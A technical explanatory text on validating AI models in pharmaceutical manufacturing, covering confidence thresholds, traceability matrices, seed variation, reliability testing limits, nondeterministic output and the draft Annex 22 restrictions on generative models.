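Suppose the model classifies a vial only if its confidence reaches a minimum, and a person inspects the rest, taking ten seconds per vial. The figures are illustrative averages for a batch of 20,000 vials, 200 of which are defective.

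| Minimum confidence | Undecided vials | Inspection time | Defective vials the model accepts | Good vials the model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 | 200 |
| 90% | 400 | 1.1 hours | 3 | 90 |
| 99% | 1,600 | 4.4 hours | 1 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 6,000 | 16.7 hours | 0.4 | 10 |

The first 400 inspections send three defective vials to inspectors instead of leaving them to the model, or one for every 133 inspections. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 99% takes 600 inspections for each additional defective vial, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes more than 7,000. Inspectors will also miss some of the defects in the vials they receive. Since a missed crack is worse than a wasted vial, the company could require 99% confidence to accept a vial and less to reject one, which would leave fewer vials to inspect.

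The company has to use the validation set to fix the threshold before the acceptance test, and the test plan must state how undecided vials count. Otherwise a model could look excellent by returning "undecided" for every difficult case. If it returns "undecided" for 20 of 299 cracked vials and catches the other 279, the test shows a detection rate of at least 98.9% instead of 99%, and only for cracks on which the model gives a verdict. The acceptance criteria should also limit the share of undecided vials.

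### Confidence on unfamiliar vials

The "undecided" outcome works only if difficult inputs get low confidence scores. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, considers the confidence threshold a meaningful control for a classifier calibrated on a defined range of inputs, but not for a language model, which can be fluent, confident and wrong. A classifier can also be confident and wrong outside its range, because the formula returns a score for any photograph.

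Suppose a toy model computes a vial's crack score as 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 3))), where x is the contrast of the sharpest line in the picture. In the training set, good vials have a contrast of about 1 and cracked vials about 5, which give scores of about 0.018 and 0.982. A cold vial covered in condensation has a contrast of 0 because the fog hides everything, including any crack. Its score is 0.002, so the model accepts it with 99.8% confidence, compared with about 98.2% for a clean, undamaged vial.

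Raising the threshold to 99% would make the results worse here, because the clean vials would become undecided and the fogged one would still pass. Smaller changes can also make a fixed threshold unreliable. In the experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues, the new resizing method lowered every picture's anomaly score, and many defects fell below the unchanged threshold.

The line already sends blurred, dark or incomplete photographs to a person, whatever the model's score, and the company could add similar rules. For the toy model, a minimum contrast of 0.5 would catch the fogged vial. But real photographs can be unusual in far more ways, and such rules will catch only the ones someone thought to measure.

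## What tracing requirements to tests can and cannot establish

The vial company now has test results, heat maps and confidence thresholds for its model, as well as qualification records for the camera, the gate and the fill-height program. An inspector will want to know which record supports which requirement. Companies show this in a traceability matrix.

In the current Annex 11, the European Commission (2011) asks only that user requirements be traceable throughout the system's life. Clause 6.5 of the draft revision calls for "documented traceability between individual requirements", the design specifications beneath them and the matching test cases, and the company must maintain these links as the system changes. Under clause 9.5, test cases that do not trace to a requirement or specification "do not meet the requirements to qualification and validation". If a technician spent a week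 running unusual vials past the camera and found nothing wrong, the work would not count as validation unless the tests traced to a written requirement or specification.

### Why three vials can be enough for ordinary software

The links for the fill-height check run from the 9.8 mL requirement through the specifications to one module of the program, and the tests at 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9 mL refer to that requirement.

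The company can generalize from three vials because a reviewer can follow these links to the code and confirm that nothing else in the module affects the verdict. The tests then cover every volume, if the measurement is accurate and the reviewer read the code correctly.

The same three tests would be much weaker evidence if no one could read the code. Suppose the program also counts vials, and a fault resets the limit to zero after 65,536 of them. All three tests would pass, and with 20,000 vials to a batch, the fault would first appear in the fourth batch. Someone reading the module would have a fair chance of noticing the counter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so engineers cannot assume that a program behaves smoothly between the points they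 tested.

### A matrix for the vial line

This illustrative matrix has three rows for ordinary functions and two for functions that the model learned.

| Requirement | Design | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Log every manual change to a setting, with the user, time, old and new values, and reason | Logging module and its database table | Change the lamp limit from two accounts, read the log, then try to edit it |
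| Divert every vial that gets the verdict "reject" | Signal routine and gate timing | Force "reject" verdicts at production speed and count the diverted vials |
| Send vials with blurred, dark or incomplete photographs to a person | Checks on focus, brightness and completeness, with their limits | Run photographs just inside and just outside each limit |
| Detect at least 98% of cracked vials | Model 1.0, all parameters | 149 cracked vials, no misses allowed |
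| Detect at least 90% of vials with glass particles | Model 1.0, all parameters | 29 vials with glass particles, no misses allowed |

The requirements for cracks and glass share one design entry, the entire model. If an engineer deleted the signal routine, the gate would stop working but the audit trail would keep working. Nobody can delete crack detection without affecting the rest of the model, because the same parameters contribute to every score. Heat maps do not solve this problem because they highlight parts of a photograph, not the parameters that implement "detect cracks".

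Verifying the crack requirement therefore depends on a statistical sample. Under the sample size formula, 149 detections without a miss are enough to support the 98% claim, but they do not guarantee that the component will detect a given crack.

A matrix can easily hide this difference. If the company had tested only three cracked vials, the cell would still contain a test and a tick, like the cell for the reject signal. Adding a column for the basis of each claim, such as "code review and tests" or "sample of 149, no misses", would help.

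### What a complete matrix establishes

An inspector can use the traceability matrix to confirm that every written requirement has a test, but some tests may still have unmet criteria when the system is released. Clause 9.8 of the draft Annex 11 allows this only if the company has documented an assessment that the deficiency will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. A badly formatted report might qualify, but an unmet criterion for detecting cracks would not.

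The matrix also connects the evidence to a known version of the system. The company can record the hash of the model's parameter file, a short string calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if even one parameter does. The name "Model 1.0" is not enough, because someone could overwrite the file and keep the name. If the model on the line has a different hash from the one in the matrix, the test results are for another model.

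When the company changes something, the links between requirements and tests show which tests to repeat. If it replaced the gate, it would repeat the reject signal test. A new lamp affects every photograph, so the company would repeat the photograph checks and both detection tests. Retraining the model would also require repeating both detection tests, even if the developers had added only pictures of glass to the training data. Engineers can often argue that changing one module of an ordinary program leaves a distant module unaffected, but they have no basis for that argument when a model uses all the same parameters to meet both requirements.

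### What it leaves open

The matrix does not cover behaviour that nobody specified. The vial company never wrote that the verdict must not depend on which gripper holds the vial, so no test checks this. Ordinary software has the same weakness, but a reviewer can also trace the code back to the requirements and ask the programmer about any line that no requirement explains. A reviewer cannot trace a model's parameters in this way.

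The evidence also applies only to inputs like those in the test sample. The deviation tool that learned from a sterile site's reports and then misgraded reports from a packaging site could have had a complete traceability matrix for the sterile site.

A passed test also does not show why the model passed. The matrix would record 149 detections out of 149 even if the model had responded to the orange marks on the trays.

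### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Suppose a toy model computes its score as a × crack + b × mark, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. In the training and test photographs, cracked vials have both features and good vials have neither. Any model with a + b = 1 then gives every cracked vial a score of 1 and every good vial 0. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 and another with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 would both get perfect test results. On the line, where there are no marks, and with a threshold of 0.5, the first would score a cracked vial 0.9 and reject it, while the second would score it 0.2 and accept it.

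*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The model the developers get may depend on the random seed, a number that determines random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters.

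The researchers, most of them at Google, trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed to classify everyday photographs. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was only weakly related to accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would not have helped much in finding one that handled corrupted pictures well.

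They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The models' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two models had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The pixelation was extreme, and a company that kept to a narrow intended use would never give its model such pictures. The camera experiment is closer to what could happen on the vial line. If the company switched to a new type of camera, its old test results would not show how well the model would work, and another model with the same test score might perform better or worse.

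### What later experiments found

In speech recognition, a test on the same kind of data as the training set can also miss large differences between versions of a model. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech model six times with different seeds, using 460 hours of recorded books. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a more varied collection of speech, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the version that did best on the books did worst. Training on 960 hours of more varied data reduced the seed's influence on the differences between groups of speakers but did not eliminate it.

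Their results also show that an ordinary confidence interval reflects the choice of test recordings but not the choice of seed. For the group of speakers with the highest error rate, the 95% interval for one version was 1.76 points wide, while the error rates of the six versions spanned 4.68 points. This does not invalidate the vial company's acceptance test, because the company uses the same frozen model it tested. But it would be a mistake to apply the test result to the next version, even if the developers used the same data and settings.

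Changing a network's random seed can change its predictions for individual images without changing its average performance much. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five types of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, their main experiments compared 50 networks that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests found no difference in performance between the networks within a group, with two exceptions. Yet the share of images on which the networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one design to 50% for breast ultrasound with another.

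The 50% figure needs care because "could not tell apart" partly reflects a lack of test images. Accuracy on breast ultrasound varied by as much as 16 percentage points between networks of the same design. More accurate networks also tended to disagree less. The vial company could run several models and send a vial to a person if they disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this approach improved both accuracy and stability, but it would not catch a crack that all the models miss.

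Some properties vary much more than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. This measure had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds. The paper contrasts that with an earlier study of 50 image networks, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The comparison is rough because the measures and networks differ, but a company that needed robustness would have to measure it for each version.

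Two models may give the same answer for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity" and looks for it by comparing which features seem to support the answer in each model. But different explanations do not prove that the models work differently, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Seeds also make it harder to tell which of two training methods is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty from a finite test set. In simplified form, the variance of the measured difference between methods A and B is

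V / n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here n is the number of test images, V depends on how much results vary between images, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. A larger test set reduces only the first term. If δ is 1 percentage point for both methods, the standard deviation of the difference cannot fall below √2, or about 1.4 points. Even with an unlimited test set, a company that trained one model with each method would need a gap of about 2.3 points to keep the chance of choosing the wrong method below 5%. In the simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, realistic test sets required gaps of more than 3 points. The 1-point figure comes from studies with a few hundred images and may be too high for larger datasets.

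The vial company can reduce this risk by adding stress tests, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend. It could alter photographs in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as shifting the brightness within the permitted 5%, and count how often the verdict changes. If its requirements limit how often the verdict may change, the stress test gets its own row in the matrix. The company could also train five versions of the model with different seeds, stress-test them all and choose the most stable one before the acceptance test.

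### Proving very low failure rates

A larger test set supports a stronger claim, but only up to a point. In civil aviation, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate something similar by testing. If a program fails on each input with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

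P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

They considered a program that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Testing can take impractically long even when engineers fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, which some hoped would save time. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the reliability requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

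Systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system got one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. A computer can likewise run the vial model on stored photographs far faster than vials pass the camera, but the supply of real cracked vials limits the company's testing. The company would need about 3 million of them to show that the model misses no more than one crack in a million. At ten per batch and one batch a day, collecting them would take more than 800 years.

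The company does not need such a low miss rate, because cracks are rare. If ten vials in a batch of 20,000 are cracked and the model misses 2% of them, about one vial in 100,000 leaves the line with an undetected crack. Halving the number of cracks would help patients as much as halving the model's miss rate, and it might be easier to demonstrate, because a drop from ten cracks per batch to five would be obvious within a few batches.

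Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked what someone should expect after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for a further time t after running without failure for t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore one half. Roughly the same reasoning applies to the vials, so a model that has caught 299 cracks in a row has about an even chance of catching the next 299. At ten cracked vials per batch, the company should be prepared for a miss within the next 30 batches. A miss would be consistent with the claim that the model detects at least 99% of cracks, since even a model that detects 99% would miss about three in 299.

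Good evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of success with the same development method, could make an observer more confident, but such records are usually short. Starting again from no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next product will succeed as (n + 1) / (n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. If the vial company's training procedure had already produced five good versions, the chance for the sixth would be 6/7, or 86%, but that version would still need its own acceptance test.

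Faster computers have since made it possible to run many more tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their article and still considered its basic message valid. They argued that as the number of tests grows, it matters more whether the test equipment and the method of deciding the right answer can be trusted. For the vial model, the right answers come from expert labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a million test photographs cannot support a claimed error rate of one in a million.

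Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a universal limit on what tests can prove, such as the figures of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that other writers had attributed to them. They replied that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible.

### Tests without a script

All the tests in the matrix have written steps, but people often find faults by trying things nobody planned. In its software assurance guidance, FDA defines unscripted testing as testing in which written instructions do not prescribe the tester's actions. Two forms are error guessing, in which testers use their knowledge of past failures to decide what to try, and exploratory testing, in which they design each test using what they have just learned. FDA accepts that unscripted testing may sometimes be better even for a high-risk function.

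For exploratory testing, FDA suggests setting objectives with pass and fail criteria, but no step-by-step procedure. For error guessing, a company needs no test plan. For both, a short summary of the testing is enough for the record.

The draft Annex 11 is stricter. Under clause 9.4, evidence takes the form of executed test scripts, and clause 9.7 requires enough detail for someone to repeat the test correctly. An exploratory test could satisfy clause 9.5 if its objective referred to a requirement, but it would probably not satisfy clauses 9.4 and 9.7. However, clause 2.3 allows alternative practices if the company has proven and documented that they provide at least the same level of control. A company selling in both markets would be safer using scripted tests for acceptance and unscripted ones to look for problems beforehand.

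A problem found this way can lead to a requirement, such as the numbers-only rule in FDA's spreadsheet example. A European company could list such a rule as a requirement in its matrix, with the repeated test beside it.

Suppose a technician tries unusual vials on the vial line and discovers that the model accepts a cracked one with a greasy fingerprint over the crack. The company could turn this finding into a traced requirement in five steps:

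1. Record the vial, the photograph, the model version and the verdict.
2. Decide whether vials with fingerprints belong in the intended use.
3. If they do, add them to the input sample space as a subgroup with its own acceptance criterion.
4. Retrain the model if necessary, then test it on new cracked vials with fingerprints.
5. Add the requirement and the test to the matrix.

This takes much more work than fixing the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's rule blocks all text, so one repeated test is good evidence that the problem is gone. A retrained model that rejects the technician's vial may only have learned to recognize that vial. To show 98% detection for this subgroup, the company needs another 149 cracked vials, and it must also repeat the tests for ordinary cracks and glass.

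An ordinary control may work better, such as wiping every vial before inspection or adding a program that detects smudges and sends those vials to a person. If the program used fixed rules, the company could read its code, but would still have to check that the rules recognize real fingerprints.

Some findings cannot become new requirements. The technician might find a cracked vial that the model accepts for no apparent reason. Without knowing what the vial has in common with other missed vials, the company cannot define a subgroup or collect more examples. It can only investigate the vial as a failure of the existing crack requirement and look for similar cases later.

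### Adding links to hazards, data and training runs

The usual traceability matrix starts with a requirement and ends with a test. Two methods from outside the drug industry add links that suit a trained model better.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described one of them, learning assurance, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Aviation engineers traditionally trace requirements down to code, but this does not work for learned parameters. EASA therefore adds steps for managing the data and checking the training process, and draws the process as a W instead of a V. Engineers first define the conditions in which the model must work, then derive data requirements from them. They record where the data came from and how they processed it. They verify the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, because the conversion can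 change its outputs.

The other method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Its users start with the hazards of the whole system and work out what the learned component must do to control them. Later stages cover the model's data, training, verification and deployment. The result is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim.

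With these additions, the crack requirement at the vial company might have the following links. The details are illustrative.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient receives an injection from a vial that is no longer sterile |
| Requirement | Detect at least 98% of cracked vials |
| Data requirement | Include cracks in the sidewall, neck and base, from every filling machine |
| Training data | Set 7, with the source and label history of each vial |
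| Training run | Run 31, with its settings, software versions and seed |
| Model | Version 1.0, with its hash |
| Test | 149 cracked vials, none missed |

The company recorded in its description of the intended use that all the cracked vials for training came from one filling machine. The data requirement would have exposed this weakness, and the developers could have collected cracked vials from the other machines before they trained the model. If the company later learned that one expert had mislabelled vials for a month, it could identify every model trained on those labels.

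The link to a hazard prompts the company to ask whether 98% is good enough for patients, not just whether it matches the inspectors. It may also lead to controls outside the model, such as a gentler gripper. The company could add both kinds of link to its matrix without waiting for the final text of Annex 22.

Neither method identifies the parameters that detect cracks. A link from the data to the model records how the developers made the model, but the same data with another seed could have produced one that handles a new camera differently. Even the same seed may not reproduce the model exactly. Ginjala and colleagues could not attribute all the variation between their versions to known random choices such as the order of the training data, partly because they had not forced the processors to do arithmetic in a fixed order. The company should therefore keep both the parameter file and the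 record of how it was made.

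## Handling nondeterministic output and generative models

People often use "nondeterminism" for three kinds of variation, each of which needs a different response. The random seed used in training has no further effect once the developers freeze a model's parameters, so a company deals with randomness in training by testing the exact version it will use. The other two kinds arise while a model is in use. Language models use random sampling by design, but a company can usually switch it off. Small rounding differences can affect any model and are harder to remove.

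### Sampling and rounding

Suppose the vial company uses a language model to send each deviation report to one of three departments: equipment, sterility or records. A specialist there grades the deviation independently. The model gives each possible answer a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The table shows the result for a hypothetical report about a door left open in a clean area, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

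| Temperature | Equipment | Sterility | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 (always take the highest score) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most probable answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. At a temperature of 1, the model assigns the report to the equipment department in two thirds of runs and to the sterility department in about a quarter. At a temperature of 0, it always chooses equipment, which is right if the report belongs there but wrong if it belongs with sterility.

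Rounding differences arise because computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of addition can change a total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of requests it processes together (the batch size). A supplier's server often batches requests from different customers, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

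These tiny differences matter when two possible next words are almost tied. The software may then pick a different word, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. In the vial model, a score could move from 0.4999999 to 0.5000001 and turn an "accept" into a "reject". Very few vials score that close to the threshold, and a computer on the line that always processes photographs in the same way should give repeatable scores. After replacing the graphics card, though, the company should rerun a set of stored photographs and compare the results.

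### Reproducible output and its cost

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured the effect of batching. They sent the same request to a large open model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. The team rewrote the main calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

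The reproducible software was slower in a speed test on a smaller model. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first reproducible version took 55, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. Later the same month, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its reproducible mode.

This would not be a problem for a factory that files a few deviation reports a day. But a company can only use these methods if it runs the model itself or its supplier offers them. They also don't help if the supplier replaces a hosted model with a new version.

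### Repeatable errors are still errors

Two models can each find 98% of cracked vials but differ in repeatability. One always gives the same result for the same photograph, so it misses the same 2% every time. The other has a 98% chance of finding the crack on each run, whatever the photograph, and its errors are independent. The chance that it finds the crack in a given vial ten times in a row is only about 82% (0.98¹⁰).

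On the line, each vial passes the camera once. With ten cracked vials per batch, both models miss an average of one every five batches, so patients would receive no more cracked vials with the variable model than with the other.

In some ways the repeatable model is more dangerous. If a worn gripper starts making cracks of a kind that the repeatable model cannot detect, the model may miss all ten in a batch, which the variable model would almost never do. The company could also cut the variable model's miss rate from 2% to about 0.12% by running it three times on each vial and taking the majority verdict. This would not help the repeatable model, because it would give the same verdict each time.

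Real language models fall between these extremes. *BrainBench* (2026) put 100 commonsense questions to eight models, and all eight got the same three questions wrong in every run. Repeating those questions or switching to another of the eight models would not have helped. Other errors vary between runs. In *ListQA* (2026), a language model scored 9,045 answers from each of three other models, and the researchers repeated the scoring five times. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by no more than 0.0017 between runs, but 10% to 14% of the individual answers changed score between runs, counting even small changes.

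The stable average is reassuring about the tool's overall error rate, but some individual answers were unstable, and a batch could depend on one of them.

Grading exams is closer to the job of judging deviation reports. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI system graded handwritten university exams more than once. On three multiple-choice questions, all 15 papers in the consistency test received identical grades each time. On a drawing question worth three points, the grades differed by half a point on average, and agreement between runs was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was below 0.5 on two other questions, apparently because the system was sensitive to fine differences in phrasing. With only 15 papers, these figures are rough (the 95% interval for the drawing question runs from 0.01 to 0.80), but consistency clearly depended on the question.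 A company that measured consistency only on simple deviation reports would probably overestimate it for difficult ones.

### What determinism helps with

Determinism makes errors much easier to investigate. If the company discovers that it released a cracked vial, staff can run the stored photograph through the model again and get the same wrong verdict. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the brightness, and see which change corrects the verdict. With a nondeterministic model, the second run might give the right verdict by chance, so staff would need to run each altered photograph many times to tell whether the change had any effect.

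Deterministic output also makes retesting less work. If the company installs a copy of the vial model on a second line, it can run 1,000 stored photographs through both copies and investigate any score that differs. If the model's output varied, the company could only compare error rates. It would then need more than 1,100 cracked vials on each line to have an 80% chance of noticing that detection had fallen from 98% to 96%.

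Variable output can also be abused. Suppose the routing model sends a report about a possible loss of sterility to the equipment department in 10% of runs. A supervisor who wanted to avoid a sterility investigation could keep resubmitting the report, and would have a 65% chance of getting that result within ten attempts. Drug makers already know a similar practice from the laboratory, repeating a failed test until the sample passes. A company that uses a variable model therefore needs a rule that the first answer counts and a log of every run.

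Good records can provide some of these benefits without a deterministic model. If the software logs the input, output, model version, settings and sampling seed, staff can see what happened. They can often reproduce the output too, if rounding differences are controlled.

But determinism only guarantees the same output for an identical input, and identical inputs are rare in practice. Two operators who see the same open door will describe it in different words, so a deterministic language model could send one report to sterility and the other to equipment. Even the fixed-rule inspection device gave inconsistent results for the same vial of fibres, because each spin produced new images.

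### Measuring consistency

A consistency test therefore needs reworded inputs as well as repeated runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its 544 prompts set tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four, with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

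The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a family of prompts counted only if the model was right across repeated runs and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. All five models scored 100% on a measure that gave credit for success within four tries, so they could solve these tasks but did not do so reliably.

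The results probably overstate how often these models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The pattern of errors is more useful to a drug maker. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The vial company would have good reason to hesitate before replacing its crack detector with a general-purpose model, even if regulators allowed it.

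Two measures together show what kind of errors a model makes. If a model answers case i correctly with probability pᵢ, it has probability pᵢᵏ of being right in all k runs and 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ of being right at least once. The table averages each probability over all cases for the two imaginary crack detectors.

| Model | Right on one run | Right on all ten | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
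| Repeatable | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Variable | 98% | 82% | Almost 100% |

*MSQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in several languages, reports best and worst scores in this way, using up to 32 answers per question. A wide gap between the two means that many errors are random, so repeated runs may catch them. If the gap is narrow, most of the remaining errors recur in every run, and the company would have to retrain the model, change its instructions or narrow its intended use.

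The table also shows why consistency should not be the only criterion. The repeatable model looks far better on all ten runs, but it would let just as many cracked vials through.

### A test plan for variable output

The company could test its routing tool as follows. All the figures are illustrative.

1. Collect 299 past reports that belong with the sterility department, with labels from independent experts, and a similar number that do not.
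2. Have someone rewrite each report in three ways without changing the facts. One version should avoid giveaway words such as "sterile". An expert then confirms that the right department is still the same.
3. Add pairs of reports in which one changed fact changes the right answer, such as a leak in a filling room and a leak in an office. Otherwise a tool that ignored most of the text could look perfectly consistent.
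4. Run all four versions of each report five times, with the same settings, instructions and server as in live use. If a supplier hosts the model, spread the runs over busy and quiet hours.
5. Count the failures by report, as well as by run.

The last step keeps the company from treating the outputs as independent, which would be a serious mistake. The 20 outputs for a report about an open door are little evidence of how the model would handle a report about a torn glove. The sterility reports alone produce 299 × 4 × 5 = 5,980 outputs. If all of them are correct, the company can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such reports would produce 20 correct outputs. Applying the sample size formula to the outputs as if they were independent would wrongly support a claim of 99.95%.

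Adding different reports also strengthens the test more than repeating runs on the same ones. If every error recurs on every run, running each report ten times instead of once adds no information about the error rate. Even when the tool gets a report right in all five of five runs, its true success rate on that report could be as low as 55%.

Requiring every output to be right would fail almost any tool. One that was right on 99.9% of independent runs would have about a 0.25% chance of getting through 5,980 without an error. The company could set three criteria for the sterility reports instead:

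| What the company measures | Criterion | Result needed with 299 reports |
|---|---|---|
| First run of the original wording | At least 98% of reports right | No more than one report wrong |
| All 20 outputs | At least 95% of reports right every time | No more than eight reports with any error |
| Persistent errors | No report wrong in most of its outputs | None |

The first two results would show with 95% confidence that the tool meets the corresponding criteria. The last one catches reports that the tool consistently gets wrong, and these may share a cause that the company can find. The plan also needs a limit on how many other reports the tool sends to the sterility department, since a tool that sent everything there would pass all three.

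If the live system will run the model three times and pass disagreements to a person, the company has to test the repeated runs and the human review together. For a yes-or-no question with 98% accuracy and independent errors, the three runs would disagree about 6% of the time and agree on a wrong answer less than once in 100,000 cases. But if the same 2% of cases always go wrong, the runs will agree every time and none of the errors will reach the reviewer.

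Drug makers already test people with repeated runs, in the Knapp and Kushner method, and nobody disqualifies inspectors because their output varies.

### The exclusion in draft Annex 22

Under the current draft, the company could not use a language model in a critical application even if it did well in such a test. The draft bars models that "might not provide identical outputs" when given identical inputs (quoted by ISPE), and in a separate sentence it bars generative AI and large language models (quoted by Bioprocess Online, 2025).

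Because of that separate sentence, a company could not avoid the exclusion by making a language model deterministic. Even if it froze the parameters, set the temperature to 0 and accepted slower calculations to make them reproducible, the model would still be generative. The drafters must therefore have had concerns besides varying output. ECA Academy's *AI and Hallucinations in the GMP Environment* mentions the concern that critics raise most readily, that such models can produce false statements and lead to wrong decisions. EMA also asked experts about fabricated data and about uses in which deficiencies are hard to detect but could seriously harm a patient.

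Drapeau adds practical reasons why the draft's controls are difficult to apply to language models. A company cannot inspect a supplier's enormous training dataset, so Drapeau concludes that it cannot prove its test data were not included. This conclusion is too strong, because the company can test the model on deviation reports that its staff wrote after the supplier finished training. The problem remains for standard procedures and other texts that closely resemble material on the internet.

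Drapeau's point about explanations is harder to answer. If staff ask a language model why it sent a report to the equipment department, it generates more text, which may sound convincing without describing the calculation that produced the answer. The company could require the model to quote the sentence on which it based its choice, and a simple program could confirm that the sentence exists, but not that the model relied on it.

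The industry wants regulators to judge models by their use. In its comments on the draft, ISPE asked regulators to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if a company evaluates them rigorously and justifies them by risk. It objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, and pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* calls the draft the first document to exclude specific kinds of AI and criticizes its wording as prescriptive and restrictive. It also suggests that regulators sometimes hold digital systems to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with such systems.

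The best argument for accepting nondeterministic models is that pharmaceutical manufacturing already has many variable processes. Drapeau mentions potency tests that use living cells, whose results vary by nature, and operators, who vary even more. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes the same comparison with visual inspection. Companies measure the variation, set limits on it and keep monitoring it. They already let people whose verdicts vary decide whether a vial is cracked, so varying output alone is a poor reason to reject a model.

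The comparison with cell-based tests has limits. A laboratory knows from long experience how such a test varies and can average several results. Language models also make errors that averaging does not remove. If ten sites use the same model, all ten are exposed to the same errors, whereas ten teams of inspectors are less likely to overlook the same defects.

Some of the industry's proposals would also make weak criteria. ISPE argues that measures such as sensitivity and F1 do not apply to generated text, and suggests relevance, coherence, uncertainty and the Brier score. But sensitivity works for the routing tool, because its output is one of three departments. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so the score penalizes confident mistakes. Coherence does not penalize them, because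 a procedure can be coherent and still give the sterilization temperature for vials as 112 °C instead of 121 °C.

The draft's position is better supported for models that keep learning. If the vial model changed after every batch, the company would need 149 new cracked vials each time, and collecting them takes 15 batches. IFPMA suggests that regulators could approve plans for such models in advance, with performance criteria for each update. That would settle who permits the updates, but the company would still have to collect new cracked vials for each one.

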